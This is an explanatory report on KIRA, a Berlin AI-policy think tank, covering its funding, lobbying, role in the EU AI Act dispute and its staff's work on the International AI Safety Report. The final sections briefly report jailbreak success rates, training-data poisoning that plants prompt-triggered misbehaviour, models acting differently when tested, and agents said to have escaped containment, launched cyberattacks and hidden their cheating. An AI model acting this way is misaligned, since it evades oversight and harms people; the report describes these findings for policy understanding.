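# KIRA, the Berlin think tank on AI risks and impacts

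## What KIRA is, who runs it and who pays for it

KIRA is a small non-profit think tank in Berlin that works on policy for general-purpose AI. Its name stands for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, roughly "Centre for AI Risks and Impacts" (KI is the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence), and its English name is the KIRA Center. Daniel Privitera founded and runs it. It is funded by donations, which came to less than €200,000 in 2025. It names three people as its lobbyists.

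General-purpose AI can do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can each draft a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form. Narrow AI does a single job, such as helping a driver stay in lane. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both kinds. Most of it governs particular uses of AI, and a separate part places duties on the companies that provide general-purpose models.

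KIRA itself has lobbied the German government on the AI Act, a German AI Security Institute (a state body that would study threats from advanced AI and advise the government) and the expansion of the country's computing capacity for AI. Its staff have also held outside posts. Privitera was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and is a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which his colleague Philip Fox co-wrote. These roles are not necessarily evidence of KIRA's influence, because an appointed expert can shape a document without his employer having a say in it.

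Germany's state pension insurer, Deutsche Rentenversicherung Bund, runs a separate AI project also called KIRA, and the two are easy to mix up in a search. *A start-up with 130 years of experience* (Zettl, 2025) mentions the insurer's project in an account of an event for Berlin companies.

### Founding and legal form

The best available founding date for KIRA is 15 March 2023, when the business year begins in its first annual accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023*. Privitera may have planned KIRA, or even begun the work, earlier; the accounts show only when the company began keeping books.

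Neither of the two short biographies of him discussed below explains why he set KIRA up. The release of ChatGPT four months earlier may have prompted him, but this is a guess. A better clue is the heading on each page of the accounts, where the tax advisers put the words "Aufklärung über KI Gefahren" (public education about the dangers of AI) after the company's name. KIRA describes itself in broader and milder terms in its entry in the German lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026). There it undertakes to help politicians and the public understand modern AI and to promote a constructive debate about its opportunities as well as its risks. Its stated goal is a future in which advanced AI systems are useful, safe and fair.

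KIRA is a gUG, or *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft*. An *Unternehmergesellschaft* is a form of German limited company (GmbH) that founders can start with almost no share capital, whereas an ordinary GmbH needs €25,000. KIRA has €1,500. In return for the lower requirement, the company must keep a quarter of each year's profit as a reserve, and KIRA set aside €13,547 from its first surplus of €54,188. The "g" means that the tax authorities recognise the company as serving the public benefit, so it must spend its money on its charitable purpose and cannot pay profits out to its owners.

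In its first nine and a half months, KIRA took in €74,500 in donations and about €14,900 from sales. It spent about €35,200, leaving around 60% of its income at the end of the year. The accounts do not name the donors, so KIRA's first funder is unknown.

KIRA entered the lobby register on 2 January 2024. EU negotiators had agreed on a text of the AI Act in December 2023, which left KIRA to press the German government to approve that text in the Council, where the member states vote.

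### The people

Privitera is the only managing director in the register. AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*, a biography for a speaking engagement, gives his title as founder and Executive Director and lists his two outside posts. *Daniel Privitera* from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs direct their giving, covers much the same ground and mentions no role for him at the charity. Neither biography includes his education or earlier career. KIRA's 2024 accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2024*, list a salary of €60,000 under a heading for managing directors who are also shareholders, so Privitera, as the only managing director, very probably owns at least part of the company.

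Anton Leicht came to KIRA from politics. Until December 2022 he was a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, which KIRA had to disclose when it named him as a lobbyist. He has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics. MINT's *Anton Leicht*, an older profile, describes him as a doctoral candidate at Bayreuth University working on who should have a say in the choices that AI agents make. Tech Policy Press' *Anton Leicht*, from the same period, calls him a policy specialist with KIRA.

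It is unclear whether Leicht still works at KIRA. *Anton Leicht*, his biography at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, lists him as a fellow in its Technology and International Affairs Program. He studies the political economy of AI and the position of "AI middle powers", countries that matter in AI without leading it, and has now submitted his dissertation. The biography mentions earlier work in parliament, government and public affairs, but not KIRA. *About*, the page on his own website, doesn't mention KIRA either. However, KIRA's register entry of 30 June 2026 still lists him among the people who lobby for it. KIRA had revised that list within the previous six months, adding Fox and keeping Leicht.

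That does not settle the matter, because entries are not always up to date. KIRA sent a study on computing capacity to ministries and members of parliament on 21 September 2025, but the Lobbyregister's entry of 18 December 2025, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), does not contain it. The June 2026 entry reports staffing for the calendar year 2025, so Leicht's name may be there because he lobbied during that year. Most likely, Carnegie is now his main post and any remaining work for KIRA is on the side. In any case, his current writing should count as his own.

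Philip Fox is KIRA's European AI Policy Lead. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University of Berlin, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*. His speaker biography, AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*, lists him as a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, the scenario "Europe 2031" and its follow-up strategy for Europe. According to the biography, he also advises European governments on AI policy, but it does not name them. Both of KIRA's known policy specialists trained in philosophy rather than computer science, which fits an organisation that writes about institutions and rules and does not test models itself.

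The register entries and accounts name no one else. But in 2024 KIRA paid the flat-rate tax that German employers owe for a "mini-job", a part-time contract with very low pay, so it had at least one other employee. Salaries other than the managing director's came to €24,453 that year, less than an ordinary full-time graduate wage in Berlin.

### What the lobby register requires

Germany requires organisations that try to influence the Bundestag or the federal government to disclose their aims, staff and money in a public register. KIRA has to name the people who lobby for it and any earlier work they did for parliament, and state how many full-time posts their lobbying adds up to. It also has to list the laws or government projects it wants to affect, and attach the papers it has sent out, with the date and recipients of each. It must disclose any clients it lobbies for, and it reports none.

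The financial part covers the main sources of income, the annual cost of lobbying, public grants above €10,000, membership fees and donations. It gives amounts in bands of €10,000. KIRA must name a donor who gave more than €10,000 and also more than a tenth of all donations in that year. For KIRA the second threshold is the higher one, so a donor could give up to €14,750 in 2024 and stay anonymous. In 2025 the limit was between €17,000 and €18,000.

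These are KIRA's own figures. The annual accounts attached to the entries provide a partial check, but the tax advisers who prepared the accounts did not audit the documents they used.

### Two years of figures

The December 2025 entry covers the calendar year 2024, and the June 2026 entry covers 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| Cost of lobbying | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
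| Lobbying staff, in full-time posts | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
| Joel Richard | €40,001–50,000 | not named |
| Mercator Stiftung | not named | €10,001–20,000 |
| Public grants above €10,000 | none | none |

Donations rose by about a fifth, while the cost of lobbying rose to between 2.2 and 3 times its earlier level. That was partly because there were more posts, but the cost per post also rose, from €33,000–€42,000 to about €50,000.

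According to its accounts, KIRA spent €142,763 in 2024. Lobbying made up between 28% and 35% of that. KIRA spent €90,362 on salaries and social contributions and €27,384, nearly a fifth of the total, on travel. The next largest expenses were legal and consulting fees and staff training, and the accounts list no rent.

KIRA had not attached accounts for 2025 to its June 2026 entry, but the minimum share it spent on lobbying can still be estimated. It began 2025 with €67,388 in the bank and received at most €180,000 in donations, its only listed source of income. Even if it had spent all of that, lobbying would have made up at least 44% of its spending. KIRA's spending therefore shifted towards lobbying, at least in its own bookkeeping, but some of the shift could come from how it classifies its work. An organisation has some discretion over whether to count the hours spent on a policy paper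 as research or lobbying, and KIRA does not publish how it decides.

For 2024, KIRA listed "economic activity" as its second source of income, after donations, but its accounts for that year contain no sales. The entry probably stems from 2023, when KIRA had sales of €14,790, before value added tax, from what German tax law treats as an ordinary commercial business, and €145 from an activity tied to its charitable purpose. The €14,790 splits into two equal amounts of €7,395 (€8,800 with tax), which looks like one fee in two instalments. The customer had paid only the first by the end of 2023, when KIRA was still owed €8,955 in total.

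A year later that claim was no longer on the balance sheet. The 2023 accounts list the tax on it as not yet due, and the 2024 accounts list exactly the same amount as due. This happens when a customer settles an invoice from a small business that pays value added tax on money received. The "economic activity" of 2024 was therefore most likely a late payment for work done in 2023. The accounts do not show what the work was or who it was for. In 2025 the item is gone and donations are the only source of income left.

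### The donors

The GTR Foundation is KIRA's most important donor. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, lists a Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin, which belongs to the technology investor Jan Beckers and funds work on testing language models, understanding their inner workings and the global governance of AI. The register gives no details about KIRA's donor beyond its name, so the match is an inference, but the city and subject fit, and a second GTR Foundation in Berlin with the same interest is unlikely.

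Beckers made his money in internet companies. According to the Founders Pledge page *Jan Beckers*, he started six businesses before he turned 29, co-founded the company builder IONIQ and invested early in the delivery service Delivery Hero. He is now chief investment officer of BIT Capital, where he is responsible for funds called "Global Internet Leaders", so he earns his living from technology shares while also paying for work on technology's dangers. Founders Pledge also hosts Privitera's biography, so the two may have met in its circle, but neither page shows that the charity arranged the donation.

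The register names Reinhard Wiesemann, the largest donor of 2024, and Joel Richard, but gives no profession or place of residence for either. The donor listed as "Mercator Stiftung" is presumably Stiftung Mercator, a large private foundation in Essen, although a Swiss foundation shares the name. Its donation is listed in the band from €10,001 to €20,000, but under the one-tenth rule it must have given more than €17,000 to appear in the register.

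The bands also allow an estimate of how much KIRA depends on GTR. In 2024 the foundation provided between 20% and 27% of donations, based on the bands and the total of €147,500 in the accounts. In 2025 its share was between 61% and 71%.

This happened because GTR gave more while donations from everyone else fell by at least a third, from €107,500–117,500 to €50,000–70,000. Wiesemann cut his contribution, and Richard either stopped giving or fell below the disclosure threshold. The total still grew, but if GTR had given the same amount in 2025 as in 2024, KIRA would have received at most €110,000 in donations, less than it spent on lobbying alone.

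The biographies of Privitera and Fox both call KIRA "independent", and its funding supports that description with respect to both AI companies and the state. No AI company is among the named donors. An unnamed one could have given only a little, because all the donors below the threshold together contributed at most about €27,500 in 2024 and €22,000 in 2025. KIRA also receives no significant state funding, so a ministry that disliked its proposals could not cut its budget.

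KIRA is in a weaker position towards its main donor, GTR. The register describes every large contribution as a donation towards the company's charitable purpose, which, unlike a commission, does not buy a particular study or conclusion. But a foundation that exists to reduce risks from technology does not need to give instructions, because it can choose a group that already shares its concerns and stop funding it if the group changes its mind. KIRA would quickly feel the loss of this funding, since two thirds of its donations come from one source and its cash at the end of 2024 would have lasted less than six months. None of the published figures shows that GTR has influenced a position KIRA took. The dependence is still relevant, particularly when KIRA recommends that the government spend more on the field its main donor cares about.

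### Contact with parliament and government

KIRA disclosed two papers that it sent to the federal authorities in 2025. On 17 March it sent a three-page paper on the AI Security Institute to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and for the economy. The 31-page computing study of 21 September went to more recipients, including the new digital ministry, the research ministry, the environment ministry and, for the first time in these disclosures, the Bundestag's parliamentary groups and individual members.

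Little is documented beyond these two mailings. KIRA says it holds workshops and brings together people from science, politics, business and civil society, but its entry has no dates or participant lists. The details of Fox's advice to European governments are equally hard to establish.

The register's format partly explains this. It covers written statements and their recipients, and KIRA's entry has no heading for meetings or telephone calls. Any conversation between Privitera and a Chancellery official would therefore not appear there, though for a think tank of this size such conversations may well matter more than the papers it sends. The recipient lists show that KIRA sent something to the Chancellery, five ministries or a parliamentary group, but not whether anyone there read it.

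## The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models in the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk, so its provider would have to document it, test it and allow for human supervision, while the provider of a spam filter would have hardly any duties. The drafters had narrow AI in mind, and ChatGPT came out a year and a half later.

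A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme because it has no particular use. The company that trains it cannot know whether a customer will use it to build a recruitment tool or a recipe app. Under the draft, the model itself was therefore not high-risk, and the duties fell on whoever later turned it into a high-risk product. That could be a firm of twenty people that has never seen the training data and cannot repair a fault in the model.

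The member states in the Council wanted to move some of the duties to the original provider but did not settle the details. The European Parliament went further and, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wanted developers to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, meet minimum standards of safety and cybersecurity, and supply usable documentation. These duties would have applied to every developer of a "foundation model", the term most negotiators then used for a general-purpose model.

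By October 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text in closed meetings known as the trilogue. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed tiered obligations. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes three tiers: transparency requirements for all foundation models, additional requirements for "very capable" ones, and a further tier for general-purpose systems with very many users. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google called for removing the last tier and warned that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk.

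The talks stalled on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. Several governments spoke against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The resistance came mainly from Germany, France and Italy. Time was also short because the June 2024 elections would bring a new Parliament and Commission.

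### The case for self-regulation

The three governments explained their position on 18 November in an informal position paper, or "non-paper", titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They start from the principle that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, drew a comparison with the programming language C, which criminals can use to write malware. Lawmakers ban the malware but not the language (quoted in Willison, 2023). The German industry association Bitkom added that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent what other companies' applications will do. On this view, providers could not comply with a law that held them responsible for those applications.

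The governments also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law. This objection was serious in 2023, when researchers had no settled way of testing a model for dangerous abilities. A code of conduct is easier to correct than an EU regulation, which takes years to amend, and it can also apply outside the EU. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, had promoted a code for AI developers in the G7. He told a parliamentary committee that countries could control AI's security risks only by working together, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023).

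Another concern was that Europe would lose the few companies it had that built such models. Aleph Alpha and Mistral had far less money than OpenAI or Google, so the same paperwork would cost them a larger share of it. The trade association DigitalEurope (2023) cited a compliance cost of well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees. However, that figure is for bringing one AI-enabled product to market under the Act as a whole, so it is weak evidence of the burden on model developers. It could even support regulating them, if better information from the developer made compliance cheaper for the small company.

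The governments proposed requiring each developer to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), objected that the plan contained no external check and no sanctions. The first objection is too harsh, and the second leaves out the possible later penalties. But those penalties would have required an observation period, repeated breaches and a new impact assessment, so a developer could have ignored the code for years with little consequence.

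### KIRA's position

Privitera took the other side on 24 November in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), an interview headlined "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". He was then head of KIRA and a doctoral candidate at Oxford. In Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024), KIRA states that it wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, with binding rules such as transparency and evaluation duties. It wanted model providers to be responsible for meeting these rules, and not only the users, who in this context are mostly businesses that build on a model.

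KIRA entered this description in April 2024, when the text of the law was known, and it closely resembles that text, so it may reflect some hindsight. But the interview appeared two weeks before the deal, so KIRA already supported graded rules before the outcome was settled. This put KIRA between the opposing sides. Parliament had wanted duties for every developer, Germany, France and Italy explicitly rejected a two-tier approach, and by 1 December the Commission and the Spanish presidency both favoured one, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.

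The argument for binding rules is that a voluntary code depends on its least willing signatory. Most of the strongest models came from American companies, so self-regulation in Europe would largely have depended on those companies' priorities. Visser (2023), who conducted the interview, introduced it as an explanation of why letting US developers write their own rules would harm Europe. One reply is that binding European rules could lead American companies to release their models later in Europe, or not at all.

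The fullest case for placing the duties on providers is in an open letter that AI researchers sent to the German government on 28 November. Marcus quotes it at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* and names five signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. None of the five is from KIRA. The signatories argued that only the provider knows the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weak points. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), made the same point in economic terms in Verfassungsblog (2023), arguing that correcting an error once in the model is cheaper than correcting it a thousand times in the products built on it.

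Bitkom's objection is still partly right. A provider can make a model less likely to write malware, but it cannot tell whether a bank in Lisbon will use the model to reject loan applications unfairly. The two arguments concern different risks, and a law can divide the duties by risk. KIRA's wording allows for this because it makes providers responsible and not *only* users, but the non-paper rules it out by leaving the binding duties with the application.

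Leicht and Dominik Hermle made a related economic argument that November in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation* (2023). Leicht signed it as a doctoral student, so it does not state KIRA's position. The two expected Europe to have many companies that use foundation models but hardly any globally competitive ones that build them. Duties on the builders would then fall mostly on foreign firms and relieve European ones. The forecast is the weak point, because a rule justified by the lack of competitive European developers might make it harder for them to compete. Aleph Alpha did stop competing to build the largest models in 2024, but Mistral continued.

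Transparency through documentation lets a business learn what it is buying and gives a regulator something to inspect, but it relies on the developer's description. An evaluation can reveal an ability that the developer did not know about or preferred not to mention. The governments' complaint about untested norms applies mainly to evaluations, because how well a duty to evaluate works depends on the quality of the available tests.

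Limiting the strict rules to the strongest models addressed the concern about start-ups. According to a second open letter that Marcus quotes, the rules would affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each worth more than $100 million. This part of KIRA's position drew criticism from both sides. Bitkom held that size does not measure risk, while Hacker wanted basic safety standards for all foundation models because weaker models can also do damage.

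### The December agreement and its two levels

The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. The deal follows the two-level design, which the final Act keeps.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. A Code of Practice later turned these duties into detailed commitments.

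"Systemic risk" here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Regulators cannot observe this risk directly, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it does not depend on a regulator's choice of tests.

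Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, shows how the estimate works. The model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter and token:

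6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The result is 3.8 times the threshold, so the presumption applies. A second method uses the hardware figures. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, this gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about a sixth, which would matter only for a model close to the threshold.

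### How the threshold has aged

In 2023 the threshold was just below GPT-4, then the strongest public model, and few other models exceeded it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models over the threshold. The letter's figure of fewer than 20 companies could still be right, since one company can train many models, but a model above the threshold is no longer exceptional.

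Strong models below the threshold are the bigger problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1 builds on a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and the later training that turned this model into R1 added only a small fraction. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, was among the best open models of its day. It uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations before its final rounds of training.

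Developers have learned to get more from each computing operation, and a fixed threshold cannot account for this. Google's doubts about the thresholds and Bitkom's doubts about model size as a measure of risk have therefore held up well. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German information research institute, repeated the criticism in the Commission's 2025 consultation, arguing that training compute alone is a weak indicator of a model's abilities or actual risks.

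The legislators had foreseen some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act, and the statements that the Council of the EU (2024) published when it adopted the law include a request to keep the classification method up to date. The threshold still works tolerably well as a first filter, because a model above it is worth examining. Used alone, it would miss models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023. The category "the strongest models" in KIRA's demand therefore remains workable only if the Commission uses its power to designate models by their abilities.

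### How Berlin came to vote yes

The December deal still needed the approval of the member states. On 13 December, KIRA analyst Fox (2023) wrote in *Base model regulation in the AI Act* that the deal was the right step but had gaps. He argued that the two levels were good for European start-ups and would not harm Aleph Alpha, and called for adjustments and formal adoption. KIRA states in the register that it urged the federal government to vote for the text in the Council.

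The German government was divided: the economics and justice ministries led on the AI Act, while Wissing, of the liberal FDP, withheld his agreement. He told the Bundestag's digital committee, also on 13 December, that he would examine the written text and did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. Reinhard Brandl of the opposition CDU/CSU said that he liked this position but did not have the impression that it had been part of the negotiations. Wissing replied that his ministry had played an important part.

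Germany's choice mattered because four or more governments that together represent over 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. Germany, France and Italy have about 47%, so they needed only one more country. Without Germany, the other two have about 28% and would have needed at least two more countries with another 7%. France was still resisting parts of the deal in January.

Several groups pushed for the Act to be accepted. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), the association of German AI companies, criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that the Act's failure might do more damage because it would bring months of uncertainty. The creative industries also appealed to the government in Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), citing the 1.2 million people who work in their sector.

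Wissing gave up his opposition on 30 January. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg (2024), he said he had campaigned "until the very end" for rules friendlier to innovation and would now use the available freedom in applying the Act. Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (2024) reported that he spoke of a compromise, but the law itself shows little sign of one, since a source told Agence Europe that the text had seen few last-minute changes. Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for the news site Euractiv, wrote that Wissing gave way because his coalition partners had left him isolated, and that Berlin's decision then tipped the balance against Paris. On 2 February all the member states approved the Act.

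None of these accounts mentions KIRA, and neither of the two papers in its register entry concerns the AI Act. The register entry is only weak evidence that KIRA stayed out of the dispute, because organisations have had to declare such projects and attach their papers only since March 2024, a month after the vote. KIRA may well have written to ministries in January without any public record of it.

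Even so, KIRA is unlikely to have affected the vote. The two leading ministries already supported the deal, and the minister who still had to be persuaded had objections opposite to KIRA's. The coalition had reason enough to press him because it wanted to avoid abstaining on Europe's main AI law, and an association of AI companies asking for legal certainty would have influenced a liberal minister more than a ten-month-old think tank. KIRA could have helped officials who already agreed with it argue their case, but no one in government has publicly credited it with that.

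## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, while the EU was still arguing about foundation models, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments attending agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). Britain chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as Chair. He signed the open letter to the German government later that month. The UK government (2025) announced that its AI Security Institute would host the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home.

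The Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments can reduce them. It does not recommend specific policies. The UK government drew on the practice of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, when it set the report's guiding principles. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the Chair makes the final decisions on the Safety Report's content.

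### The editions and KIRA's part in them

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January with contributions from 96. The team added two shorter "Key Updates" that autumn because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first covered capabilities and risks, and the second, *Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts.

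The author lists give Privitera and Fox these roles:

| Edition | Privitera | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Lead writer | Not listed |
| First full report, January 2025 | Lead writer | One of 28 in the writing group |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Writing group, as "Interim Lead 2026" | Writing group |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Special Adviser to the Chair, then consultant | One of four core writers |

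Fox is also an author of the first Key Update, and Leicht was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. Privitera's AIDAQ biography lists him as a lead writer, which is accurate for the first two publications. The lead writers of the 2026 edition were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Privitera advised Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became a consultant to the team.

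### Who decides what the text says

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two publications. The Chair appoints the writers and decides the scope and final wording. The participating states and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts and meets at least twice. Panel members cannot veto a sentence, but if they still disagree with a near-final version, they can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

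The rules do not define a lead writer's job, but the 2026 edition describes how the text is drafted and reviewed. The writing team drafts a passage on cyberattacks, for instance, and outside specialists comment on it. The consolidated draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers, the lead writers and the Chair consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. A lead writer therefore probably has more say than an ordinary contributor over the structure of the text and how firmly it states a finding, but Bengio can overrule him.

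Companies had no part in the interim edition, because Bengio wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers of the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed a US Commerce Department lawyer on the panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition lists no American nominee. *TIME* ran the headline "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report" on 3 February 2026, according to the references in the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*.

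The Safety Report cannot be taken as KIRA's view. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or the governments involved. KIRA appears in it only as the employer of two contributors, and is not among the civil society organisations that reviewed the drafts. Privitera and Fox were still willing to put their names to its account of the evidence, alongside people who doubt the more extreme scenarios. Two well-known sceptics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, contributed to both full editions.

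### The risks it describes

All three main editions sort the risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. In a malfunction, the system causes harm that nobody intended. This category includes invented facts, but also loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses, arise from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" in a different sense.

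The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment and added one on human autonomy, which covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It also introduced forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

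As a safeguard, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers look for inputs that get around this training. The *Second Key Update* cites a study, open to the public, in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers' figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show a falling success rate, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

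A safeguard can reach that rate even if it stops most individual attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067

If attempts were independent, a safeguard that blocks 93% of them would fail at least once in ten attempts about half the time, and at least once in fifty about 97% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real attackers learn from their failures and some models resist certain attacks altogether. It helps explain why Bengio and colleagues recommend no single safeguard and instead describe "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine training, filters and monitoring so that one layer can catch what another misses.

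Attackers can also interfere earlier, during a model's training. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it later receives a particular prompt. Some research found that this number hardly depends on the model's size. Developers train on so much text that 250 documents are very hard to find.

Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the ones that AI replaces.

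The 2026 edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and its conclusion on loss of control is now much less reassuring. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026) described agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

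### How KIRA describes the risks

In its own statements, KIRA puts more weight on the state and its security. Implisense's *Kira-Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)* gives KIRA's registered purpose as informing people about possible dangers to democracy from advanced AI and about ways to develop and use AI safely. Tax law may explain part of this wording, because a charitable company has to choose its purposes from a statutory list that includes promoting democracy and education but not AI safety.

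KIRA writes about security when it addresses the government. Its Lobbyregister entry *AI Security Institute* (2025) refers to AI-enabled threats to national security, and *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024) calls AI a central aspect of economic and security policy. The Safety Report covers much of the same material in its sections on manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, but gives comparable space to unreliable systems and the effects on work. It also leaves the political conclusions to its readers, while KIRA asks for a particular law or institute.

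Fox has gone further in a personal capacity. *About — Europe 2031* (2026), which Fox wrote with Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and others, says there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong and names human extinction as one of the worst cases. It cites the Safety Report as an authoritative work on such risks, but Fox helped write both texts, so the citation is not independent support. The Safety Report is also more reserved. Its interim edition found no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes are. Privitera gave feedback on *Europe 2031*, but it states that the people it thanks do not necessarily agree with it, so none of this establishes a KIRA position on extinction.

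### Too alarming or too cautious?

Critics often object that research on extreme risks draws attention away from people AI is already harming, such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. The interim edition records a related complaint from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel. He found the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also saw a significant omission in the lack of attention to fundamental rights assessments, which examine a system's effects on people's rights before its release.

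Bengio acknowledged in the same edition that it left out important issues because of the short schedule, and promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI. He kept that promise in the January 2025 edition, where the section on the environment was the longest in the chapter on risks, but the 2026 edition dropped that section. Biological and chemical weapons and loss of control together took up about 29% of the pages on individual risks in 2026, up from 22% in 2025. Page counts are a crude measure, but critics dislike a shift in this direction.

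The 2026 edition gives two reasons for its narrower scope. The first is that policymakers most need help where the evidence is thinnest, because waiting for proof could leave them too late to prevent severe harm, while acting too early could entrench measures that do not work. The second is that the UN has set up its own scientific panel on the wider effects of AI. The panel's preliminary report covers human rights, democracy, child safety and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and Bengio is one of the panel's two co-chairs. This division of labour is reasonable as long as ministries read both reports, because the Safety Report contains little about discrimination.

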